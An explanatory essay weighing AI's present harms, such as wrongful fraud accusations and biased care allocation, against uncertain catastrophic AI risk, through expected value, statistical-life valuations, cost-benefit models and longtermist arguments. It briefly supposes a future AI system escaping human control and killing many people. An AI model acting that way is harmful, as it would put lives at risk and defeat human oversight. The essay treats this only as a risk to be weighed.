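# Weighing present AI harms against uncertain catastrophic AI risk

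## What is being compared when present AI harms are set against catastrophe?

People often weigh two kinds of concern about artificial intelligence (AI) against each other. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as wrongful arrests and lost benefits. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI will cause an event that kills or disempowers people on a very large scale. It includes existential risk, which is the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover, such as extinction. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophic event, though many researchers take the possibility seriously. How to compare present harms with catastrophic risk is a question for ethics and the study of risk, and it matters in practice when the same money or political effort cannot address both.

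Suppose a foundation has $5 million left to spend this year. It could pay lawyers and caseworkers to help families whom a benefits agency's automated system has wrongly accused of fraud. Or it could fund research that slightly lowers the chance of a future AI system escaping human control and killing a great many people. In a real case of the first kind of harm, described by Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, the Dutch tax administration relied on AI risk profiles and pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty with false accusations. The foundation could later count the families its lawyers helped to get their money back, but it would probably never learn whether the research had prevented anything.

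### How the dispute arose

Critics were already calling the fear of superhuman AI a distraction in 2016. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, who that year called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". It also quotes Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, who had compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Some of those worried about superhuman AI replied that the problem was far bigger than anything current systems could cause.

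The dispute reached the wider public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a temporary halt to some AI development. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing.

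That did not satisfy the critics, because much of the argument was about the word "priority". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that treating extinction as a global priority "necessarily implies that we will divert attention and resources" from matters such as privacy, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. They objected to the rank given to research on extinction, but did not want the research to stop. Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected other replies in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wanted attention to go to bias, privacy and environmental damage because such things "are actually happening", which is an argument from certainty. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, argued that research funding and attention are limited, which is an argument from scarcity and would hold even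 if both dangers were equally certain. Others accused the signatories of trying to steer regulation, a charge that may affect whom one trusts but does not help to compare the harms.

Brauner and Chan, who had helped collect the signatures, replied in August that setting present harms against catastrophe was a "false dichotomy". They argued that both kinds of harm arise because engineers do not know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended and because competition rewards firms that release them early.

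Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from people concerned with present harms. He places himself mostly in the other camp, so his reading of the tone deserves some caution, though his quotation from Hinton is consistent with it. Hinton called the replacement of humanity by smarter machines "a more serious threat" than bias and discrimination, but also said that those needed urgent attention. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, think such acknowledgements change little. They argue that if one side multiplies even a small probability by the number of all future people, no present injury can ever compete, so one framework will always override the other.

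Both positions were still in the news in the autumn of 2026. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) wrote of "about a 50% chance we all die" in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. A few days earlier, the *Los Angeles Times* commentary *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) had complained that such warnings distract from job losses and the environmental damage of data centres. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reported the same complaint from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school.

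Most researchers stay out of the dispute between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how far each one engaged with the other field's concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly confrontational. A paper on a narrow technical problem could be classed as disengaged without any ill will from its author, so the figure is better evidence of separation than of hostility.

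### Five contrasts inside "present versus future"

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises the critics' complaint that a focus on low-probability, high-impact risks diverts talent, funding and attention from immediate, realised harms that fall mostly on marginalised groups. This complaint combines the probability, size and timing of harms, each of which could matter without the others. Prunkl and Whittlestone similarly argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate how advanced an AI system is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. The choice between present harm and catastrophe involves five contrasts that need separating.

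One comparison is between certain and uncertain harm. The accused families have lost money, while the disaster may never come. But even when the harm is certain, the remedy may not work. The lawyers may lose their cases, so a grant to them is also a gamble, though its odds are better known.

Another comparison is between harm now and harm later, though technology in use today can also cause later harm. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from today's algorithms could have very long-lasting and even irreversible consequences for inequality, which would make them long-term effects of present systems. Catastrophe could also come soon. Häggström wanted to drop the label "long-term" because many forecasts of the time until the decisive breakthrough had fallen from decades to single-digit years.

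The contrast between identified and statistical victims goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1968 that people will send money to save a particular sick child and ignore a hospital budget on which more lives depend. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki 2018) traces the later definitions. An identified victim is a particular person known to be suffering a harm or to be at high risk of it. A statistical victim is someone who will probably be harmed but whom nobody can yet pick out. Żuradzki keeps the word "statistical" for a narrower class, where there is no fact about who would have been harmed. An identified victim does not have to be known by name. The standard example in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012) is a person lying injured in a wrecked car, whom a rescuer can point to.

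The distinction between identified and statistical victims does not match the distinction between present harms and catastrophes, though people tend to assume that present harms have the identified victims. Brauner and Chan describe an algorithm that a health system used to allocate care according to need. It estimated need from past spending, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. The harm was real, but patients who received less care got no letter of refusal, and even with full records it would be hard to tell whose illness would have gone better under a fairer rule. The victims of extinction would include everyone alive, so we know who they would be but not whether it will happen. On Irving's estimate, each living person already runs a high risk of death from AI and would count as an identified victim by the definition above.

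Present harms and catastrophe are also contrasted by how many people they affect. The Dutch case alone involved tens of thousands of families, although present harms are often pictured as individual misfortunes. A machine also would not have to be superhuman to cause mass death. Richards and colleagues point out that a flawed and rather unintelligent system could kill millions if it were built into the controls of nuclear weapons.

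Finally, some losses can be reversed, as when a tax office repays a family, and others, such as extinction, cannot. Other harms are final for the people who suffer them but not for humanity, such as the deaths of as many as 180 people in a primary school that, according to the *Los Angeles Times* column, US forces bombed after relying on AI to pick the target. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population would be far larger, but it would also belong in this group because humanity might recover from it.

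Sætra and Danaher suggest that the two camps could borrow companies' risk matrix, which plots likelihood against impact. In their tentative version, human extinction through runaway AI has low likelihood and very high impact, while bias has extremely high likelihood and lower overall impact. Each side would at least have to state its estimates. But the matrix doesn't show when a harm occurs or whether anyone can identify the victims, and it counts permanence as part of impact. People could therefore agree on every entry and still disagree about what to fund.

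### Four terms for making the comparison

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes a case in which you can remove only one of two threats. One hundred Texans face certain death, and eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all of them will be killed.

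- Texans: 1 × 100 = 100 expected deaths prevented
- New Yorkers: 1/10,000 × 8,000,000 = 800 expected deaths prevented

By expected value, with each life counting equally, you should protect the New Yorkers, although in all likelihood none of them would have died.

A marginal comparison asks what the next unit of money or effort achieves in each use, not which problem is larger in total. With invented figures for two problems that injure people equally badly:

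- Problem A injures 1,000,000 people a year, and the next $1 million spares 20 of them.
- Problem B injures 50,000 people a year, and the next $1 million spares 300 of them.

The next million should go to problem B, though A is twenty times as large. Much of the public dispute is about the total size of each problem. Irving's 50% is an estimate of how large the danger is, and the foundation cannot work out from it how far $5 million of research would reduce that danger. Nor can anyone work out from the number of families ruined in the Netherlands how many of them one more caseworker could help. Richards and colleagues come close to asking what additional money would achieve when they ask whether "extra funding" for research on AI and labour now matters less than work on existential risk. They offer no estimate, and point instead to how widely opinions differ.

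The last two terms, ex ante and ex post, describe the point in time from which we judge an option. Judging it ex ante means looking at the prospects it gives each person before the outcome is known. Judging it ex post means looking at the outcomes it may produce and how people fare in them. Philosophers use these terms when they ask from which temporal perspective people should object to a moral principle, as Suikkanen puts it in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. In another of Francis's cases, a lottery will select 800 of the eight million New Yorkers at random to be killed, and a Californian called Ted is sure to die. You can save either Ted or the 800.

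- Ex ante: Ted's risk of death is 1; each New Yorker's risk is 1/10,000.
- Ex post: if you save the 800, one person dies; if you save Ted, 800 people die.

Taken one at a time, nobody has a complaint as strong as Ted's. Taken by outcome, saving him costs 800 lives.

Each New Yorker runs the same risk in both of Francis's cases, and the expected number of deaths is the same. But the lottery is certain to kill 800 people, whereas the original threat kills either everyone or no one. An extinction risk is all-or-nothing like the original threat. An automated benefits system with a known error rate is more like the lottery, because each claimant faces only a small risk before it runs, but hundreds of them will lose their income.

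### When the two aims conflict

This arithmetic forces a choice only if both aims need the same scarce resource. Compensation that the tax office pays from its own budget, for example, takes nothing from a foundation's research grants. If a single measure reduces both dangers, as Brauner and Chan expect of independent audits, there may be no trade-off.

Häggström divides the total resources, C, into those for catastrophic risk, A, and those for present harm, B, so that B = C − A. If C is fixed, any increase in A reduces B by the same amount. If alarm about catastrophe draws new money and attention to AI as a whole, so that C grows by more than A does, B grows too. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and the preliminary studies he cites suggest that C is not fixed.

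The answer can also differ by resource. The foundation has a fixed $5 million, so it must choose. Legislative time is nearly fixed too, since, as Richards and colleagues remark, governments pass only a certain number of laws each year. The scarcity of public attention is harder to judge, and Sætra and Danaher treat it as something the two camps could investigate together instead of assuming.

### Why one verdict does not settle the rest

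Where a real conflict remains, moral theories differ on which of the five contrasts matter. In a theory that simply maximises expected value, probabilities and numbers matter, but whether anyone can identify the victim does not, and in the theory's plainest form neither does the date of the harm. Under contractualism, an act is right if one can justify it to each affected person individually, and the ex ante form of this view favours Ted. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prunkl and Whittlestone expect someone who believes this to work on fairness and social justice, whatever they think about certain versus extreme harms. Müller and Spielkamp prefer a framework of rights, in which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation.

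So the foundation's trustees could agree that a death in twenty years is as bad as a death today and still vote differently. One might think that a family already in debt has a stronger claim to help than any unknown future victim. Another might give such claims no extra weight and care most that extinction, unlike the other losses being compared, leaves nobody to repair the damage.

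## What does expected value say if only people alive today count?

Müller and Spielkamp objected to a calculation that counts all future people. Several economists and philosophers have instead counted only people alive now, applying the method US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. On their figures, catastrophe still looks like a large danger, but it is much harder to say whether the next billion dollars should go to preventing it.

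### The price of a small risk

The method requires a price for preventing a death. The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) explains that agencies derive this value from small risks rather than by pricing any particular person's life. Suppose people will pay at most $90 each to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Then 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million to prevent, on average, one death.

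Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to find out what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Researchers can ask them, or look at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they get for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wages. Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that oversees regulation, admits that wages are noisy evidence, since a car worker may not know how dangerous the plant is.

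The usual round figure of $10 million is now low. The current value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, because the department adjusts it for prices and real incomes. Agencies also discount later benefits. They use annual rates of 3% and 7% under 2003 guidance, which the White House budget office reinstated in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. At 7%, a life saved in ten years counts for about half as much as one saved today.

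In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued an air pollution rule without putting a dollar value on the health benefits. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, called this a major break from precedent. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency's reason was that the dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than they deserved. If that is a fair complaint about air pollution, whose health effects scientists have studied for decades, it is a stronger one about AI catastrophe.

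### One American's risk over ten years

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. No such event has ever happened, so they cannot estimate its probability from past frequencies. They use estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risk. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. He got the AI figure by multiplying together a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does.

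Shulman and Thornley then go from the century to one person's decade:

- Chance that none of the three happens in a century: 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one.
- Risk per decade, if it stays constant: 1 − 0.83^(1/10) ≈ 1.85%.
- Risk to each person, if 5 billion out of 9 billion die: 5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1.03%.
- Risk to each American, after allowing for the 6.45% who will die of something else in that decade: about 1%.

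They put this at about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

The same steps for AI alone are simple arithmetic on Ord's 10%, not a result of Shulman and Thornley's:

- Risk per decade: 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%.
- Risk to each person: 5/9 × 1.05% ≈ 0.58%, or about 0.6%.

Across 340 million Americans, 0.58% comes to nearly two million expected deaths in ten years.

Assuming that the three risks are independent makes little difference. Assuming a constant risk matters more, and Shulman and Thornley say that the danger from AI may lie mostly beyond this decade. Ord's 10% for AI is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which could include a permanent loss of human control that leaves most people alive, but the calculation counts every such catastrophe as killing at least 5 billion. The 0.6% would drop to 0.3% if half of these catastrophes killed hardly anyone, and rise to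 1.05% if all of them killed everyone. These figures all depend on Ord's judgement, which a sceptic need not accept.

### From a risk to a budget

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has measured that effect. To make it plausible, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

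- Cut in each American's risk: 5/9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.055 percentage points.
- Expected American lives saved: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500.
- Value at $7 million a life: $1.27 trillion.
- Value after ten years' discounting at 7%: $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley chose most of these numbers to be unfavourable to their own case. Their $7 million value per life was the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, and they count all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end. Even so, the package passes the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. They think a 0.5-point cut in risk is more likely. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

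This argument supports the package as a whole, though, and AI is a small part of it. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and most of the rest goes to pandemics. The pandemic measures also have a second justification. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so a cut of 0.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of another such pandemic would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics of that size do occur, so people can support the spending without believing in a far worse one. AI safety research lacks this second justification because AI has no record of disasters on that scale.

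On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI risk research would pay for itself if it saved about 2,800 American lives at the end of the decade. That would require cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one part in 700 of the 1.05% risk above. Exceeding this low threshold would show only that the research is worth more than it costs. The benefits of a programme for people whom AI is harming now might exceed its costs by more.

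### Jones's model of how much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones, a Stanford economist, does not rely heavily on the comparison and admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

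His next argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or more than 5% of GDP per head. This calculation excludes future generations. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, so research that removed only a tenth of it would be worth $10,000 to each person.

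So Jones has to make assumptions about how well the spending works. In his baseline case, the risk is 1% within ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If money were five times less effective, or the initial risk ten times smaller, the optimum would be zero.

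To allow for the uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. He varied the risk between 0% and 2%, for example, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% was justified in 65.1% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%. When Jones published the work as a book chapter, he kept the conclusion that spending at least 1% is justified in most scenarios. The 65.1% depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability that such spending is worthwhile, and in about half of his runs, spending a year's GDP would remove more than half of the risk that spending can remove.

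The model also seems to contain a mistake, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The likely cause is a mismatch of units, because the model appears to measure spending in ten-year blocks but the value of life in single years of consumption. If so, the model's optimal shares of GDP are much too high. In the baseline case, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so optimal spending would be zero.

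Spending 1% of GDP may still be worthwhile, and we can calculate what it would have to achieve. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% at more than $310 billion a year. Ten years of that costs $3.1 trillion. At $10 million per life, it would have to save 310,000 expected lives, which means cutting every American's risk by about 0.09 percentage points. Someone who thinks the money would remove a tenth of a 1% risk should support it. In Jones's baseline case it would remove about a thirtieth. Jones told Gilson that he could not give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", which may well be true but still depends on how much the money can reduce the risk.

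In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find that even at a risk of around 1%, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. They compare this with actual spending on AI safety, which is close to zero, and call the underinvestment "colossal". But they assume that the sacrifice eliminates the risk entirely, which no research programme can guarantee. The planner also gives up consumption forever, so the result is not strictly about people alive today.

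### What would the next billion dollars do?

Suppose the government has $1 billion for research on preventing an AI catastrophe. If we value a life at $10 million, the research breaks even if it saves 100 lives in expectation. Spread across 340 million Americans, that means cutting each person's risk of death by about 3 in ten million. At the Transportation Department's current value of $14.2 million per life, saving about 70 lives would be enough.

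Now suppose the same $1 billion could correct medical software that overlooks seriously ill patients, and would surely prevent 200 deaths. The research must then save 200 expected lives to be as good, or about 6 in ten million for each American. The value of a statistical life no longer matters here, because raising it makes both programmes look better by the same proportion. What matters is how many lives the research saves, and the published assumptions give very different answers. Counting American lives only, without discounting:

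- Jones's baseline: a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, saves 0.25% of 340 million people, or 850,000. That is about 27 lives per $1 billion on average, and about 38 for the first billion.
- Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption: $400 billion saves 181,500 people, or about 450 per $1 billion.
- Shulman and Thornley's preferred assumption, a cut of 0.5 points: about 2,270 per $1 billion.

The medical programme has the higher expected value on Jones's figures but not on Shulman and Thornley's, though all three want more spending on catastrophic risk. The highest figure is more than fifty times the lowest. Shulman and Thornley's figures also cover the whole package, so they may be very inaccurate for AI research alone.

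Newer work has not settled the matter. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research early on. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. That one company's shift removes about a third of the risk or more, while in Jones's baseline it takes a full year of American output to remove a quarter. Gan says the numbers "describe a conditional scenario built from risk judgments" and are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

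Supporters of the research can fairly reply that it only has to remove a small share of the risk. If AI gives each American a 0.6% risk of death, the required reduction of 6 in ten million is one ten-thousandth of that risk. $1 billion of good research could plausibly achieve this, but a particular billion could also plausibly achieve nothing or make things worse, since Gan points out that real safety research can also make AI systems more capable. A larger total risk lowers the share that research has to remove, but it is not evidence that the research removes any.

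### Harms that a price on death leaves out

The medical programme was easy to compare because it prevented deaths. Most of the Dutch families falsely accused of fraud survived, so a count of deaths would miss nearly all the harm they suffered. It would also miss nearly all the harm from discrimination and fabricated sexual images.

Sunstein separates three objections to turning such harms into money. Regulators may not know the facts, such as how much people would pay to protect their privacy. They may have a number but doubt that willingness to pay is the right basis for the decision. Or they may think dignity is a different kind of good from money, with no equivalent sum. He imagines that people in wheelchairs would pay $200 a year to use public toilets without help. It would be absurd to charge them, and the access may improve their lives by far more than $200 would. Still, he thinks a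 government cannot avoid putting some value on dignity when it decides whether to require the access.

His remedy is break-even analysis, which means asking how large the unmeasured benefits would have to be to justify the cost. In 2014 the Transportation Department required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, even though it expected costs of $546 million to $620 million and measurable benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. It went ahead partly because the victims were often very young children, some run over by their own parents, and it judged that the standard value of a life didn't fully account for such deaths.

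The same method applies to the families. Suppose $1 billion would spare 100,000 families a false accusation of fraud without preventing any deaths, while the research would save 200 expected lives, worth $2 billion. The two are equally good if sparing one family is worth $20,000. Anyone who thinks sparing a family years of debt and suspicion is worth more than that should choose to help the families, provided they accept the estimate of 200 lives.

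Asking the families what they would pay is a poor way to find out, because willingness to pay rises with income. If one person would pay $30 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and a richer person would pay $300, this method would value the first life at $3 million and the second at $30 million. Using a single national average, as the Transportation Department does, avoids this problem within the United States but not between countries, since the same method would put a lower value on lives in poorer ones.

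Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only the 330 million people in the United States, although more than 8 billion people are alive today. They mention the benefit to other countries as a further reason to act. If the catastrophe would be global, counting everyone multiplies the number of lives the research is expected to save by more than twenty, while the medical programme still saves 200 Americans. But the billion for the medical programme could also be spent abroad, so the fair comparison is with the best use of that money anywhere in the world.

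### What living people might gain from taking the risk

Leaving out future generations does not always favour caution. Jones's model of safety spending assumes that AI will be developed. In a 2024 paper, he asked whether it should be. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who mind risk relatively little would accept a 33% chance of extinction for that growth. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, because those who already live well gain little from more consumption and would rather have more years of life.

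The answer changes if AI also cures diseases. Even the cautious people would then accept a 25% risk of extinction to halve death rates, because for someone who cares only about their own survival, death from cancer is as bad as death from AI. A trustee who counts only living people could therefore fund safety research and still oppose any delay to AI.

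## How much should a small chance of an enormous loss weigh?

The case for research on catastrophic risk depends heavily on whether we count the people who would live later if humanity survives. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, or the highest one. Its best-known argument is that there could be so many future lives that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would do more good than anything we could do for people now.

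### The argument from future lives

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10 quadrillion (10^16) lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation.

A more careful version comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. In its simplest form, it has six premises:

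- **Size:** The expected number of future lives is vast. Their main estimate is 10^24, which allows for space settlement and conscious software. Their most cautious one is 10^14, or ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years.
- **Value:** It is bad if good lives never begin, because the value of an outcome is the total wellbeing in it.
- **Time:** A life counts the same whenever someone lives it.
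- **Influence:** We can lower the risk. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more this century, and think $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000.
- **Expected value:** The better option is the one with the higher expected value.
- **Duty:** When this much is at stake, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

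For comparison, they use bed nets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000. With $1 billion to spend, their figures imply:

- Bed nets: 250,000 lives.
- AI research, counting 10^14 future lives: 1 billion lives.
- AI research, counting only the 8 billion people alive today: 80,000 lives.

By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, someone who counts only living people should buy bed nets, while someone who counts future people should fund AI safety research even if it is 4,000 times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill assume. They admit there is no hard quantitative evidence on how well AI safety work succeeds, but a critic who disputes only their estimate of its effectiveness would have to argue that the estimate is more than 4,000 times too high.

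Rejecting the premise about time has a much bigger effect. If we discounted future lives by 1% a year, a life in a thousand years would count for about one 21,000th of a life today. Ten billion lives a century, continuing forever, would then add up to only about 10 billion present lives, and the research would save the equivalent of 100,000 present lives per $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount defeats their argument, but reply that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, since a person's suffering is no less bad for happening later.

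### Pascal's mugging

The premise about expected value leads to a problem called fanaticism. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, then any certain good is worth less than a tiny chance of a large enough one.

The usual example is Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet, which holds $100, and promises to save 10^18 lives by magic in return. Suppose you think there is one chance in 10^15 that he is telling the truth. Handing over the wallet then saves 1,000 lives in expectation, while $100 of bed nets would save one-fortieth of a life. If you become more sceptical, he can promise more. Finding bigger promises less believable protects you only if your confidence falls at least as fast as the promise grows.

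One response is to ignore very small probabilities, say those below one in a billion. Any particular threshold is hard to justify, and the answer can depend on how we divide up a decision. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI research cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, well above this threshold. But if ten million people each give $100, each gift cuts the risk by only one in a trillion. Every donor would ignore that chance, though they might all agree that the $1 billion was well spent.

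Another response is to put an upper limit on value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a theory in which more wellbeing always makes the world better, but by less and less as the total approaches a ceiling. The mugger then cannot keep raising the value of his offer. The drawback is that the best thing to do today may depend on how well people lived in ancient societies, or on whether happy aliens exist, because their wellbeing brings the total closer to the ceiling.

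It is also hard to believe that badness has a limit, since doubling the number of people in a hellish future seems to make it about twice as bad. But if goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, even a tiny chance of a hellish future spread across the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach would make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

Estimates of several percent for AI catastrophe are too high to be a case of Pascal's mugging. Greaves and MacAskill report that expert judgements tend to fall between 1% and 10%. No sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities would exclude risks of that size, and people buy insurance against less likely events. The estimates may be wrong, but that is an objection to the evidence behind them, not to giving weight to risks of that size.

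The effect of a single grant is much smaller. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, the foundation's $5 million would cut it by 1 in 20 million, and a $10,000 donation by 1 in 10 billion. A safety rule also removes only a small risk from each person, but it covers so many people that it will almost certainly save some, whereas the foundation's grant will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. A trustee could therefore support a large government programme against the danger and still doubt that expected value is a good guide to this grant. But the trustee would have to explain why the programme differs from a large number of such grants.

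### Why a more dangerous world can make safety worth less

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the premises about total wellbeing and expected value for the sake of argument, but disputes the one about size. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a simple model by Toby Ord in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f without changing the risk in later centuries.

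- Expected value of the future: v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.
- Value if we are sure to survive this century: v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.
- Increase in the chance of surviving this century: f × r.
- Gain from the cut: f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk per century, r, is high or low. If r is 20%, halving it this century adds 10 percentage points to our chance of survival. Survival is worth 5v, where v is the value of one century of human life, so the gain is half of v. If r is 2%, halving it adds only one percentage point, but survival is worth 50v because humanity can expect to last longer, so the gain is again half of v. Removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

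Even one century of human life is worth a great deal. If it contains ten billion lives and the total risk is 20% a century, then cutting that risk by 1 in 100,000 saves 500,000 lives in expectation. Spending $1 billion on AI research would then do about twice as much good as spending it on bed nets, compared with 4,000 times as much in Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate. At a total risk of 1% a century, the research would save 10 million lives. The model removes most of the research's advantage but does not show that present harms should come first. It also implies that the same percentage-point cut in risk is worth less to someone who thinks the world is more dangerous.

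Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. His first criticism is that they rest on a confusion between the risk over the whole future and the risk in one century. For Bostrom's 10^16 people to live, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of doing so, it must keep the risk below about two in a million in each century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand times higher. A seemingly tiny reduction in the total risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, and most of it would have to happen in centuries we can hardly affect.

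Thorstad also objects that estimates for one danger often leave out the others. If we prevent a deadly pandemic but a war then kills everyone, we have gained only the years in between. He reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from pandemics by 1%. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total extinction risk is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

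The remaining criticism is that many estimates assume humanity will fill whatever space it has, even though birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average woman eventually has 1.66 children. At that rate, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. With 30 billion future lives, $1 billion of AI research would save about 300,000 of them, close to the figure for bed nets.

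This is the weakest of the three criticisms. It relies on projecting birth rates over many centuries, and Greaves and MacAskill need only a small chance of a much larger population. A 1% chance that 10^14 people will live would by itself add a trillion to the expected number. But the more their argument depends on such unlikely futures, the closer it comes to Pascal's mugging.

### If the danger passes

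Longtermists can reply that the risk will not stay constant. On what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is high now because we have dangerous technology that we have not learned to manage, but it will fall to a very low level if we get through the next few centuries. Surviving this century would then give humanity a good chance of a very long future.

*High risk, low reward* gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, starting from 20%:

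| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

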